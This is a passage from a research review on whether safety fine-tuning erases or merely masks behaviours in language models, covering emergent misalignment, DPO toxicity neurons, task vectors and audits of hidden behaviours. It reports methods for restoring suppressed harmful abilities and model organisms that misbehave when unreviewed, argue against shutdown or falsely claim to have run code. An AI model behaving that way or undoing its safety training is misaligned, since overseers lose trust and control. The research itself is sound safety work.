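The two-weight linear model illustrates the last row. If the weights start at (1, 1), training on input (1, 0) with target 0 and then on input (1, 1) with target 2 moves them to (0.5, 1.5), while the reverse order moves them to (0, 1). So order matters if the model trains on each example only once. If training keeps alternating between the examples, both orders end at (0, 2), the only weights that fit both.

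Over longer training, weight decay should shrink the surviving feature at a steady rate, because it breaks the conservation law in the network y = u × v × x. With a decay rate of 0.01, v takes about 285 units of time to fall from 1.73 to 0.1, whereas the output was almost gone after 1.7 units. Weight decay also shrinks old weights in fixed-kernel models, but only a network with learned features can lose a hidden feature whose output is already zero. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reviews several theories in which a fixed kernel describes early training well and features change later. Lyu and colleagues proved that training separates into two such phases for one class of networks with weight decay. In the English and French experiment by Luo and colleagues, the output similarly changed long before the representation.

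A language model could combine parts of both columns, with rich pretraining followed by lazy fine-tuning. Its kernel would then stay fixed during safety training, but would already contain the features built in pretraining. Suppression could spread between inputs that look quite different, because pretraining had made them similar under the kernel. The features would survive almost by definition, because the gradients hardly change and they include the last layer's activations. Even safety training that cancelled the behaviour on every input would leave the features behind, unlike in the two-weight model, whose kernel contained nothing learned. We should therefore expect masking if safety training is lazy in this sense.

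### Whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy

To test for laziness, researchers usually compare a fine-tuned model with its linearized version, a straight-line approximation around the pretrained weights w₀:

linearized output on x = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here w stands for the weights after fine-tuning. The linearized model keeps the gradient at its pretrained value, so training it is equivalent to fitting a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. If fine-tuning was lazy, the linearized model and the fine-tuned network should give nearly the same outputs.

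Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 tasks, a kernel machine using the pretrained model's tangent kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On 8 of these 12, fine-tuning appeared to be lazy.

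The result depended heavily on the prompt. For sentiment, the prompt was a phrase with a blank that the model could fill with "great" or "terrible", which made the task resemble pretraining. With 16 examples per class, the kernel machine scored 88.3% on one set of film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and the kernel machine scored 56.0% against 80.3%. The paper's theory explains the difference. If a wide enough pretrained model already performs a task almost perfectly, fine-tuning needs to change it very little.

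Malladi and colleagues used generous criteria for laziness. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. They acknowledge choosing these thresholds by hand. The theory also fits safety training poorly, because it assumes that the model's error is small at the start. A model that readily explains how to rob a bank gives refusals a low probability, so its starting error is large. The theory would apply better to a later round of training on a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

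The title of Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, promises more, but the result comes with a condition. They add a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) × |w − w₀|², which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. With this pull, they prove that the distance the weights travel stays below a fixed limit:

|w(t) − w₀| ≤ C × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

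The constant C depends on the starting error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Without the pull, the limit grows in proportion to training time t. The bound on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized outputs grows with time even with the pull. The proofs assume squared error and plain gradient descent.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, using LoRA and a relative of Adam. On film reviews, the strongest pull towards the starting weights cut the distance travelled from 2.52 to 0.29. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when two probability distributions are identical), fell only from 0.54 to 0.32. Keeping the weights almost nine times closer to their starting point therefore removed about 40% of the gap. Accuracy was 89.3% with the strongest pull and 91.6% with none. The experiment shows that a developer can push fine-tuning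 towards the lazy regime, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary fine-tuning is already there.

Small weight changes don't establish that fine-tuning is lazy either, because many small changes can add up to a large change in the gradients. Kowsher and Chen found that the average weight change stayed below 0.011 in every part of LLaMA-3-8B during fine-tuning, and took this as confirmation of the lazy regime. They treat the kernel as a guide to designing a training method and don't claim it describes fine-tuning exactly.

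*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence, with different results for two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper compares the outputs of six publicly released models with those of their linearized versions. The KL divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. It was 12.7 and 17.9 for the two trained on supplied answers, so the linear approximation failed completely for those two.

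Their other measurements are consistent with this. Internal activations shifted much less under reinforcement learning, and the tangent kernel hardly changed in a test on 256 examples. Small weight changes can be misleading, however. In one supervised model, 69.5% of the weights were unchanged, a larger share than in two of the reinforcement-learning models, yet this was the model with the divergence of 17.9.

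The supervised runs taught pretrained models a new style of extended reasoning, while most of the reinforcement learning refined models that could already reason, so the amount of change, rather than the training method, could explain part of the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down, and the model gradually got worse at easier problems. None of these runs was meant to suppress a behaviour, but a reasonable guess is that in safety training, short reinforcement learning should leave most of the old features intact, while long supervised training may alter them.

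A kernel can also change in size while its directions stay the same. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its directions stay remarkably stable. The model mainly strengthens features it already has. The network y = u × v × x is an extreme case, because training only multiplies its kernel by a changing number. That network could end up either masked or clean, so predicting the outcome requires knowing the kernel's remaining size as well as whether its directions are stable.

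If reinforcement learning is close to lazy, the pretrained model's similarities determine how far a suppression spreads. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) writes each training step as a sum over the model's sampled answers, each weighted by its reward and its similarity to the query. One part of this similarity is the dot product of the last layer's activations, and the other comes from the gradients of the layers below. The activations are alike even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another.

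Tomihari proves that if these dot products are never negative, the first part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the query. If a model is rewarded for a refusal that begins with "Sorry", this part also makes "Sorry" more likely at the start of its answer to a request for a cake recipe. Only the second part can distinguish between the two requests. This predicts that suppression will at first spread widely, including to harmless requests, and that learning where to refuse requires more than the first part of the update. In Tomihari's experiment, the output layer also approached its final values sooner than the layers below. This would fit a readout that switches off before the features change, but each layer's progress was measured against its own total change, so the output layer may not have changed the most.

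### Subtracting a fine-tuning update

Another way to suppress an ability is to fine-tune a model on it, then subtract the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the pretrained weights. In a linearized model, subtracting the vector has the opposite effect to adding it, so if adding it raises an output by 3, subtracting it lowers that output by 3.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They subtracted task vectors for eight image-recognition tasks, such as identifying cars or traffic signs, while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a general control task. They did this with ordinary fine-tuning and with models that they had linearized before fine-tuning:

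| Average accuracy on the task to be forgotten | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before subtraction | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| After subtracting an ordinary update | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| After subtracting a linearized update | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of these models was not lazy. When the researchers put the fine-tuned weights into the linear approximation, accuracy on the individual tasks dropped well below that of the real fine-tuned models. Subtraction still partly worked without linearity, which they attribute to weight disentanglement, where different directions in weight space affect the model on different kinds of input. Randomly initialized networks lacked this property, so pretraining must have produced it. That favours the feature-learning view, because a kernel fixed before pretraining could not have acquired it.

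Disentanglement is imperfect, and larger updates interfere with each other. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) proposes adding a penalty during linearized fine-tuning to keep each update from affecting other tasks.

The linearized models forgot the most, measured by accuracy, but they are also the clearest case of features surviving. Their outputs depend on gradients taken at the pretrained weights, and neither fine-tuning nor subtraction changes those gradients. Adding the task vector back would restore the original outputs exactly. The 7.9% accuracy therefore measures how thoroughly subtraction can suppress an ability, not whether the machinery behind it is gone.

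## Whether a suppressed behaviour survives inside the network

It is hard to check whether a suppressed behaviour survives in a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of what pretraining taught it. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network on an artificial grammar whose rules they wrote themselves. They then stopped showing it half of the rules, and measured what it wrote separately from what it could still read. Their experiment with English and French was a less detailed follow-up.

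### A grammar with half its rules deleted

The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. It then replaces each symbol in the pair the same way, and after four rounds it has a sequence of 16 tokens. Every symbol has six possible replacements, which work like synonyms, and no pair can stand for two different symbols. Each sequence takes 15 replacements, so there are 24 × 6¹⁵ possible sequences, or about 11 trillion. The network had 12.6 million weights and saw 128 million sequences during pretraining, roughly one in 88,000 possible sequences. It learned the rules at all four levels, so it can't have relied on copies of whole sequences.

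Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on sequences built from only three of the six replacement rules for each symbol. They used the same loss function as in pretraining, with no penalty for using the deleted rules, and introduced no new rules.

To measure generation, the researchers had the network write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, identified the rule behind every pair, and calculated the share of pairs that came from deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, that share was about one half.

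The researchers measured representations by swapping synonyms. Suppose a symbol can become either "p q" or "r s", and fine-tuning keeps only the rule that produces "p q". They replaced "p q" with "r s" in a sequence and compared the network's activations shortly after the pair in the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the network treats the two pairs as equivalent. They also fitted a probe to identify the hidden symbol in sequences that used only kept rules, then tested it on sequences that used a deleted one.

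Finally, they tested whether the network used these representations. They gave it sequences whose earlier parts contained deleted rules but whose last token followed from rules that were kept, and measured how well it predicted that token.

The share of deleted rules in the text the network generated quickly fell from one half to nearly zero. The similarity between synonyms stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the network could still interpret the deleted rules, predicting the last token almost as well as the grammar allows even when the context contained them.

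Prompting would not have revealed this. When the researchers gave the network the first half of a sequence that included deleted rules, it usually interpreted that half correctly but finished the sequence with kept rules.

### Why suppression is fast

Luo and colleagues explain the fast change with a simplified model in which the features stay fixed and training adjusts only the readout. The first training step then changes the outputs in proportion to the difference between the new and old probabilities. Before fine-tuning, a token has about six possible partners, each with a probability of about 1/6, and afterwards it has about three, each with a probability of 1/3. The first step therefore raises the output for each kept partner and lowers it for each deleted one by the same amount, proportional to 1/6.

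Tokens connected only higher up in the grammar are separated by more rule choices, so one token is weaker evidence about the other and the push towards suppression is smaller. With three rules kept, the model predicts that suppression takes about √3 (1.7) times as long for each level up. The top level should take about five times as long as the bottom one, and the measured curves fit this prediction well.

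The explanation is secure only for the lowest level. Luo and colleagues also trained a linearized version of the network, which began to suppress the lowest-level rules at the same time as the real network but was slower at the higher levels. Something other than the readout must have changed in the real network, although the similarity between synonyms hardly did. The researchers leave open why the prediction works so well for the higher levels.

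### Why representations fade slowly

The slow change comes from noise. Each batch is a random sample of training sequences, so its gradient differs from the average gradient even after the network has adapted to the new data. These differences push the weights back and forth, and they gradually drift from their pretrained values.

This hypothesis makes a prediction about the learning rate. Adam rescales its updates, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate ε. If all the steps go the same way, the weight moves about ε × t in t steps. If their directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the weight moves only about ε × √t. Suppose some change requires moving a weight by 0.01:

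| Learning rate | Steps needed if all go the same way | Steps needed if directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The time needed to suppress the behaviour should therefore be inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to forget the representation should be inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates over a tenfold range, and both predictions held. In the later stage, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly as the square root of time.

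Another possibility was that the representations faded because training kept pushing the deleted rules down. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token with less than about 1/3,000 of the top token's probability. The deleted rules' share then levelled off at a small value, but the representations faded on the same schedule as before.

Weight decay makes the representations disappear sooner if it moves the weights far from their old values faster than the noise would. It shrinks every weight by a fraction ελ at each step, where λ sets its strength, so this takes about 1/(ελ) steps. A pull toward the pretrained weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor the pull changed how quickly the network stopped writing the deleted rules.

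A developer who uses such a pull to protect a model's useful abilities may therefore also preserve the mechanisms behind the unwanted ones. Leaving out the pull and training for longer is an imprecise remedy, because noise would presumably also degrade any harmless ability that the fine-tuning data don't exercise.

### Relearning the deleted rules

After the fast change but before the slow one, the network relearned the deleted rules at the three higher levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. This advantage shrank with longer fine-tuning, and by the end of the longest run it remained only at the top level.

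The rules at the lowest level took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch at every stage, even while their representations were intact. An untrained network learns these rules in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Relearning also slowed at every level before the representations began to fade, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. A relearning test therefore measures how strongly a behaviour is suppressed as well as what survives of it in the network. These relearning results come from a single training run.

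### The same pattern in natural language

In the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues machine-translated web documents and chose each sentence's language at random, so that language varied independently of content. After fine-tuning on English had stopped their model, which had about 34 million weights, from writing French, a relevant French context still helped it predict an English sentence about as much as an English context did. This benefit later almost vanished, and the model then took nearly as long to relearn French as a model trained only on English took to learn it. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which share much less grammar than English and French do.

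The separation was less clear in larger models trained by others. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python files that all used one formatting style, and saw the two timescales only in some cases. They also tested only fine-tuning on a narrower range of data, which differs from training a model to refuse, and did not study reinforcement learning.

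### What each view can claim

The fast phase fits the exemplar view because, if features are fixed and only the readout changes, the network is a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. The slow phase also fits the path formula, since the noise consists of gradients from training examples.

But the kernel's measure of similarity comes from pretraining, when the network learned to treat six different pairs as equivalent. A kernel fixed before pretraining could not have learned this equivalence or lost it later. The slower suppression in the linearized network suggests that even a kernel fixed after pretraining is not enough for the higher-level rules. The experiment therefore favours the feature-learning view over the strict exemplar view. It is also compatible with the looser exemplar view, in which training reshapes the kernel.

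### Wrappers and bypasses

Earlier studies had found surviving abilities but tracked them for less time. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count how often a letter occurs in a string. They took a network that had learned mainly to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. It was then accurate only on strings with this pattern, so it had apparently kept counting a and learned to add one. They call such an added step a wrapper. When they removed 5 to 15 neurons, the network could count a again.

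They also trained models to write short stories and then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing plot twists. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. They then trained all of them to write twists:

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned models | 12–44% | 56–88% | 75–82% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 81% |

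The fairest comparison is between the control and the fine-tuned model that also started at 12%. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control reached 31%. The other two models had not really stopped writing twists, so their head start is less informative.

Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. The later experiment by Luo and colleagues limits this conclusion to the period before noise has eroded the representations. Jain and colleagues also found that a larger learning rate did more damage to the original counting ability, which suggests a similar limit.

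Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers use for safety training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than in the original model. Training GPT-2 with DPO to be less toxic lowered its score on an automated toxicity measure from 0.453 to 0.208.

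In each layer of GPT-2, a neuron that fires adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, and some of these lists make swear words more likely. After DPO, the toxic lists were practically unchanged, but their neurons fired less because many tiny weight changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers these neurons. Multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458 without further training. The result resembles the two-weight network in which the output fell to zero while most of the feature survived.

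A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), found that this explanation was incomplete. Setting the activations of toxic neurons in four original models to their post-DPO values reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The rest of the drop came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons made the output less toxic and the others made it more toxic, leaving a net reduction.

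The success with seven neurons therefore doesn't prove that the suppression happened in those neurons. Boosting them tenfold shows that they can still produce toxic text, but the boost could be overpowering the suppression instead of undoing it. Yang and colleagues still conclude that the harmful abilities are only thinly masked, because the changes are small and widespread. An attacker wouldn't need to find the right neurons, since further training can also weaken suppression, as it did in He and colleagues' cheating model.

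Jain and colleagues found localized changes while Lee and colleagues found diffuse ones, and the training method may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used DPO, which discourages the model from moving far from its original outputs, as ordinary fine-tuning does not. They suggest that this constraint spreads small changes across the whole network. Luo and colleagues constrained the weights instead, which also preserved the underlying behaviour while keeping it suppressed.

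Safety behaviour can also be masked. Training a model to reason at length often makes it less safe, and *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that the reasoning machinery masks refusals learned earlier. Removing neurons associated with reasoning from two such models made them safer, while removing random neurons had no effect. However, damaging a model's reasoning may also make it worse at carrying out harmful requests.

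### What probes can't establish

Several of these studies rely on probes. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and it can also miss a signal because the test is too weak. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates how strong a signal must be before a probe's failure to find it is informative. Without such a calculation, a failed probe is poor evidence that the behaviour has been removed.

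Luo and colleagues fitted their probe without any deleted rules, which avoids some of these difficulties. The probe could succeed on those rules only if the network represented them in the same way as the kept ones. Their prediction test also showed that the network used this information to read. But a network can keep the ability to recognize something after losing the ability to produce it, so the fast relearning at the higher levels is better evidence that the ability to write the deleted rules had partly survived.

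A model has to recognize a request for a robbery plan in order to refuse it, so a probe that detects harmful requests after safety training may have found part of the refusal mechanism. The probe's success doesn't show whether the model could still write a good plan.

Switching off a component gives stronger evidence than a probe does. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that switching off a component shows only that the behaviour depends on it at that point in training. It doesn't show that the ability arose because the component formed.

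### An audit by limited fine-tuning

An auditor may not know where in a network to look, or which prompts bring out a hidden behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose measuring how easily a model learns the behaviour when training can change only a few of its weights. Any model learns the behaviour if training can change all of its weights, and no model does if training can change almost none. With a limit somewhere in between, a model that already has the behaviour should learn it better than one that doesn't.

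The test works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Choose a random fraction of the trainable weights and fine-tune only those, typically for 100 steps.
3. Have another language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with other fractions, and compare the results with those for a control model or for unrelated behaviours.

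The researchers built five model organisms from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each misbehaved only when its standing instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The five behaviours were agreeing with faulty reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping partway through a task, arguing against being shut down, and recommending quick fixes that do harm later. Each organism had a control that behaved well under the same instructions.

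None of the ten prompting attacks distinguished the organisms from the controls. Most were meant to make a model describe its hidden pattern, either by starting a confession for it to complete or by having it continue a report about itself. A prompt stating that nobody would review the answers would presumably have exposed the behaviour directly, but an auditor would have to think of using one.

When Kane and colleagues fine-tuned 5% of the weights, every organism showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control. For most behaviours, the gap was widest between 3% and 10% of the weights. They then trained every organism on all five behaviours, without controls. At 5%, four of the five came close to their full fine-tuning results on their own behaviour but not on the others. The exception was the organism that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to train into any of the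 five models.

The results get weaker as the setting becomes more realistic. The researchers considered 13 models with hidden behaviours from AuditBench, a suite built by others, but tested only the seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough when triggered. The test separated all seven from the original model, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. The six they left out included subtler cases, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to Russian interests, where an auditor would most need help.

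They also tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations, and separating it from two models that don't took 15% to 25% of the weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely reports having run code. With 5% of the weights, it reached 64% of the full fine-tuning score for this behaviour, but 0% for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs.

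Kane and colleagues do not present the test as a reliable audit. They have not established how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The test also requires examples of the behaviour, and the best fraction of weights varies, so an auditor has to try several.

The test shows that two models can look the same to a tester and still differ in how easily they learn a behaviour. But these were conditional behaviours that remained active under the right prompt, not behaviours that safety training had suppressed. The result also doesn't show which of the two views is right. Even with a fixed kernel, a model would learn faster if it already gave the unwanted answers a slightly higher probability, and a judge who reads only finished answers could easily miss the difference.

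### Whether there is a core under the filter

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that safety training produces a different model rather than putting a mask or wrapper over the original, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin adds that the original was never neutral, because pretraining already reflects the norms and omissions of its data. People wrongly assume that safety training works like the separate filters companies put around their models, which can be removed without retraining.

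Lin is right that the change from safety training is spread across the network. Yang and colleagues found it in neurons throughout the network, and Luo and colleagues found that long fine-tuning eventually destroys old representations. Nobody can remove safety training as a single part and be sure of recovering the original model.

The old behaviour may still be present and easy to restore. The same weights can hold two functions that respond very differently to a small change. Jain and colleagues restored an old ability by removing a few neurons, and Lee and colleagues restored toxic output by changing the input weights of seven neurons. An old ability doesn't have to be neutral or stored separately to survive.

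Pretraining may also affect how separable two tasks are inside a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Bruijns and colleagues, who found that a network pretrained on one task before another stored the two in separable circuits. Fine-tuning that network to refuse then had more targeted effects.

Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model trained to avoid certain political topics. Lin describes this censorship as "a substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy", a view closer to the masking studies than a reader would expect from Lin's general argument. Some groups fine-tuned the model on uncensored answers, while others edited or removed the weights most associated with the censorship. Groups using each method reported that the model refused less and kept most of its other abilities. The weight edits are better evidence of masking,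 because fine-tuning on uncensored answers may have taught the model the facts it then gave.

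## How far suppression spreads, how long it lasts, and what removes more

Developers can't know every input on which a model will misbehave, so safety training has to work on inputs it did not include. Some of the best evidence about how far the effects of fine-tuning spread comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to misbehave in one way and it began to misbehave in many others.

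### From insecure code to malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code containing security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the misalignment did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes.

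Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also found it after reinforcement learning, where the only training signal is a score for each answer, so they suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. The search had three steps:

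1. Compare each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. Add each of these features to the original model's activations, and check whether the model starts to misbehave.
3. Subtract the most effective ones from the misaligned models, and check whether the misbehaviour stops.

Wang and colleagues settled on ten features, and they call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their tests detected any misbehaviour.

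Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced coherent misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. In misaligned models, adjusting one feature cut the rate to about 1% in the best cases. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

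The feature-learning view easily explains the spread. Pretraining taught the model to represent malicious characters, who might well write insecure code. Strengthening that representation makes the flawed code more probable, so gradient descent strengthens it, and this also affects answers on other subjects. Training on requests for web pages can therefore change the answer to a question about boredom if the two share a learned feature, even though they have little in common on the surface.

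### Whether a single feature is responsible

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that a change of persona explains the effect. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. They found no such pattern for insecure code.

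They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the activations. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model misbehave more. The format of the data also mattered, since misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

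These results are evidence against the idea that a single switch controls bad behaviour. They are consistent with learned features, because the distances that predict how far suppression spreads are measured between representations learned in pretraining. The results therefore fit the mixed case of rich pretraining followed by fairly lazy fine-tuning.

### How far good data reaches

Good behaviour spreads too. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, almost all the misaligned answers had gone. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, although the advice was unrelated to the insecure code. However, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

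Misaligned behavior that later training suppresses on some prompts can still appear on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer in a format resembling the coding data, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

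Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset made the difference much larger. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% under the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well but gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip. Clarke and colleagues similarly found that clean examples made an unwanted trait depend on a cue.

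Their tests also weaken one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching looked aligned under the standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned a similar purpose. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

The exemplar view explains this leftover bad behaviour well, because it predicts that an old example will most affect responses to similar queries. The feature-learning view can also explain it if training ties the bad persona to features of the prompt, such as its format. The leftover behaviour therefore doesn't favour either view, though the broad effect of a few good examples favours shared features. Developers testing whether suppression has worked should include prompts that resemble known bad training data.

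### Couplings between behaviours

Emergent misalignment depends on links that pretraining happened to create. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such links deliberately. They wrote 1,000 documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated habits, such as Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They trained a model to predict these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that showed only one of the habits.

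Models that had only read the documents never showed the second habit, and neither did models that had only learned the first. Models that went through both stages showed it in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and on which of two models was used. For example, a model that had read the documents and was then taught only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging people to let their friendships drift away.

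Links could also form a chain across documents. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers, though no document mentioned both the style and whisky. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. A developer checking each document separately could not have found the connection.

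A fixed kernel could produce the observed pattern, even though training on the documents did not seem to change the model's outputs before the second stage of training. If the kernel is fixed before the model trains on the documents, the second stage uses the same similarities with or without them. The documents can then matter only by changing the second stage's starting outputs, and a sample of 100 answers can miss a small change. Suppose a model would recommend acacia trees once in a million answers, and training on the documents multiplies the odds by 1,000. The rate is then about one in a thousand, so a sample of 100 answers will usually contain no acacia recommendations. If training the model to love owls multiplies the odds by another 1,000, half its answers will recommend acacias.

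But for that to happen, training on owls would have to strongly favour acacias even in a model that had never seen the two together. The same would have to be true of quantum mechanics and the conquest of humanity, another invented pair. It is much more plausible that the documents changed which behaviours the model treats as related. Training on a different habit of the same kind, such as a love of cats, brought out the second habit in at most 10% of answers. For the owl character, that test is weaker than it looks, because the documents said that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree.

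The experiment also supports the prediction that training order matters when networks learn features, because the early data determined what effect later training had. Swapping the two stages would test this more directly.

### How a defender of the path kernel can answer

Someone who holds the exemplar view can give the same reply here as for the number lists that taught a model to love owls. The path kernel compares examples by their gradients, not their words, so training on insecure code could push a model towards malicious answers through the ordinary weighted sum over training examples.

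Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, provide some evidence for this. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code, and measured how similar each one's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. They then calculated how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where 50% is chance:

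| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the kernel showed little or no connection between the code and the harmful answers. After fine-tuning, it connected them strongly in one model and weakly in the other. A defender of the exemplar view can accept this, because the path kernel includes similarities that arise during training. But fine-tuning itself changed the measure of similarity, so this evidence supports only the looser version of the view, in which training reshapes the kernel.

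Another difficulty is that the similarity may develop too late to account for much of the change. In the path formula, an example has the most effect while its error is large, which is usually early in training. Reddy and colleagues compared the models only before and after training. They also used compressed gradients from the last four blocks of layers, so they could have missed a connection in earlier layers.

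Reddy and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence for the defender. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and they tried to find the responsible examples among the 939,343 in Tulu 3, a public training set. They used gradients from a small model that had not been misaligned to find and remove the 20% of examples most similar to unsafe answers. One automated attack's success rate then fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model, and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the 20% of examples whose content a language model judged least safe hardly helped.

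Here a kernel taken from an ordinary pretrained model predicted which examples would do harm, in a test it could have failed. However, removing 40% of the data left the Llama model no safer than removing none. The kernel's success still fits better with a view that combines stored examples with pretrained features than with a similarity measure that doesn't depend on training.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

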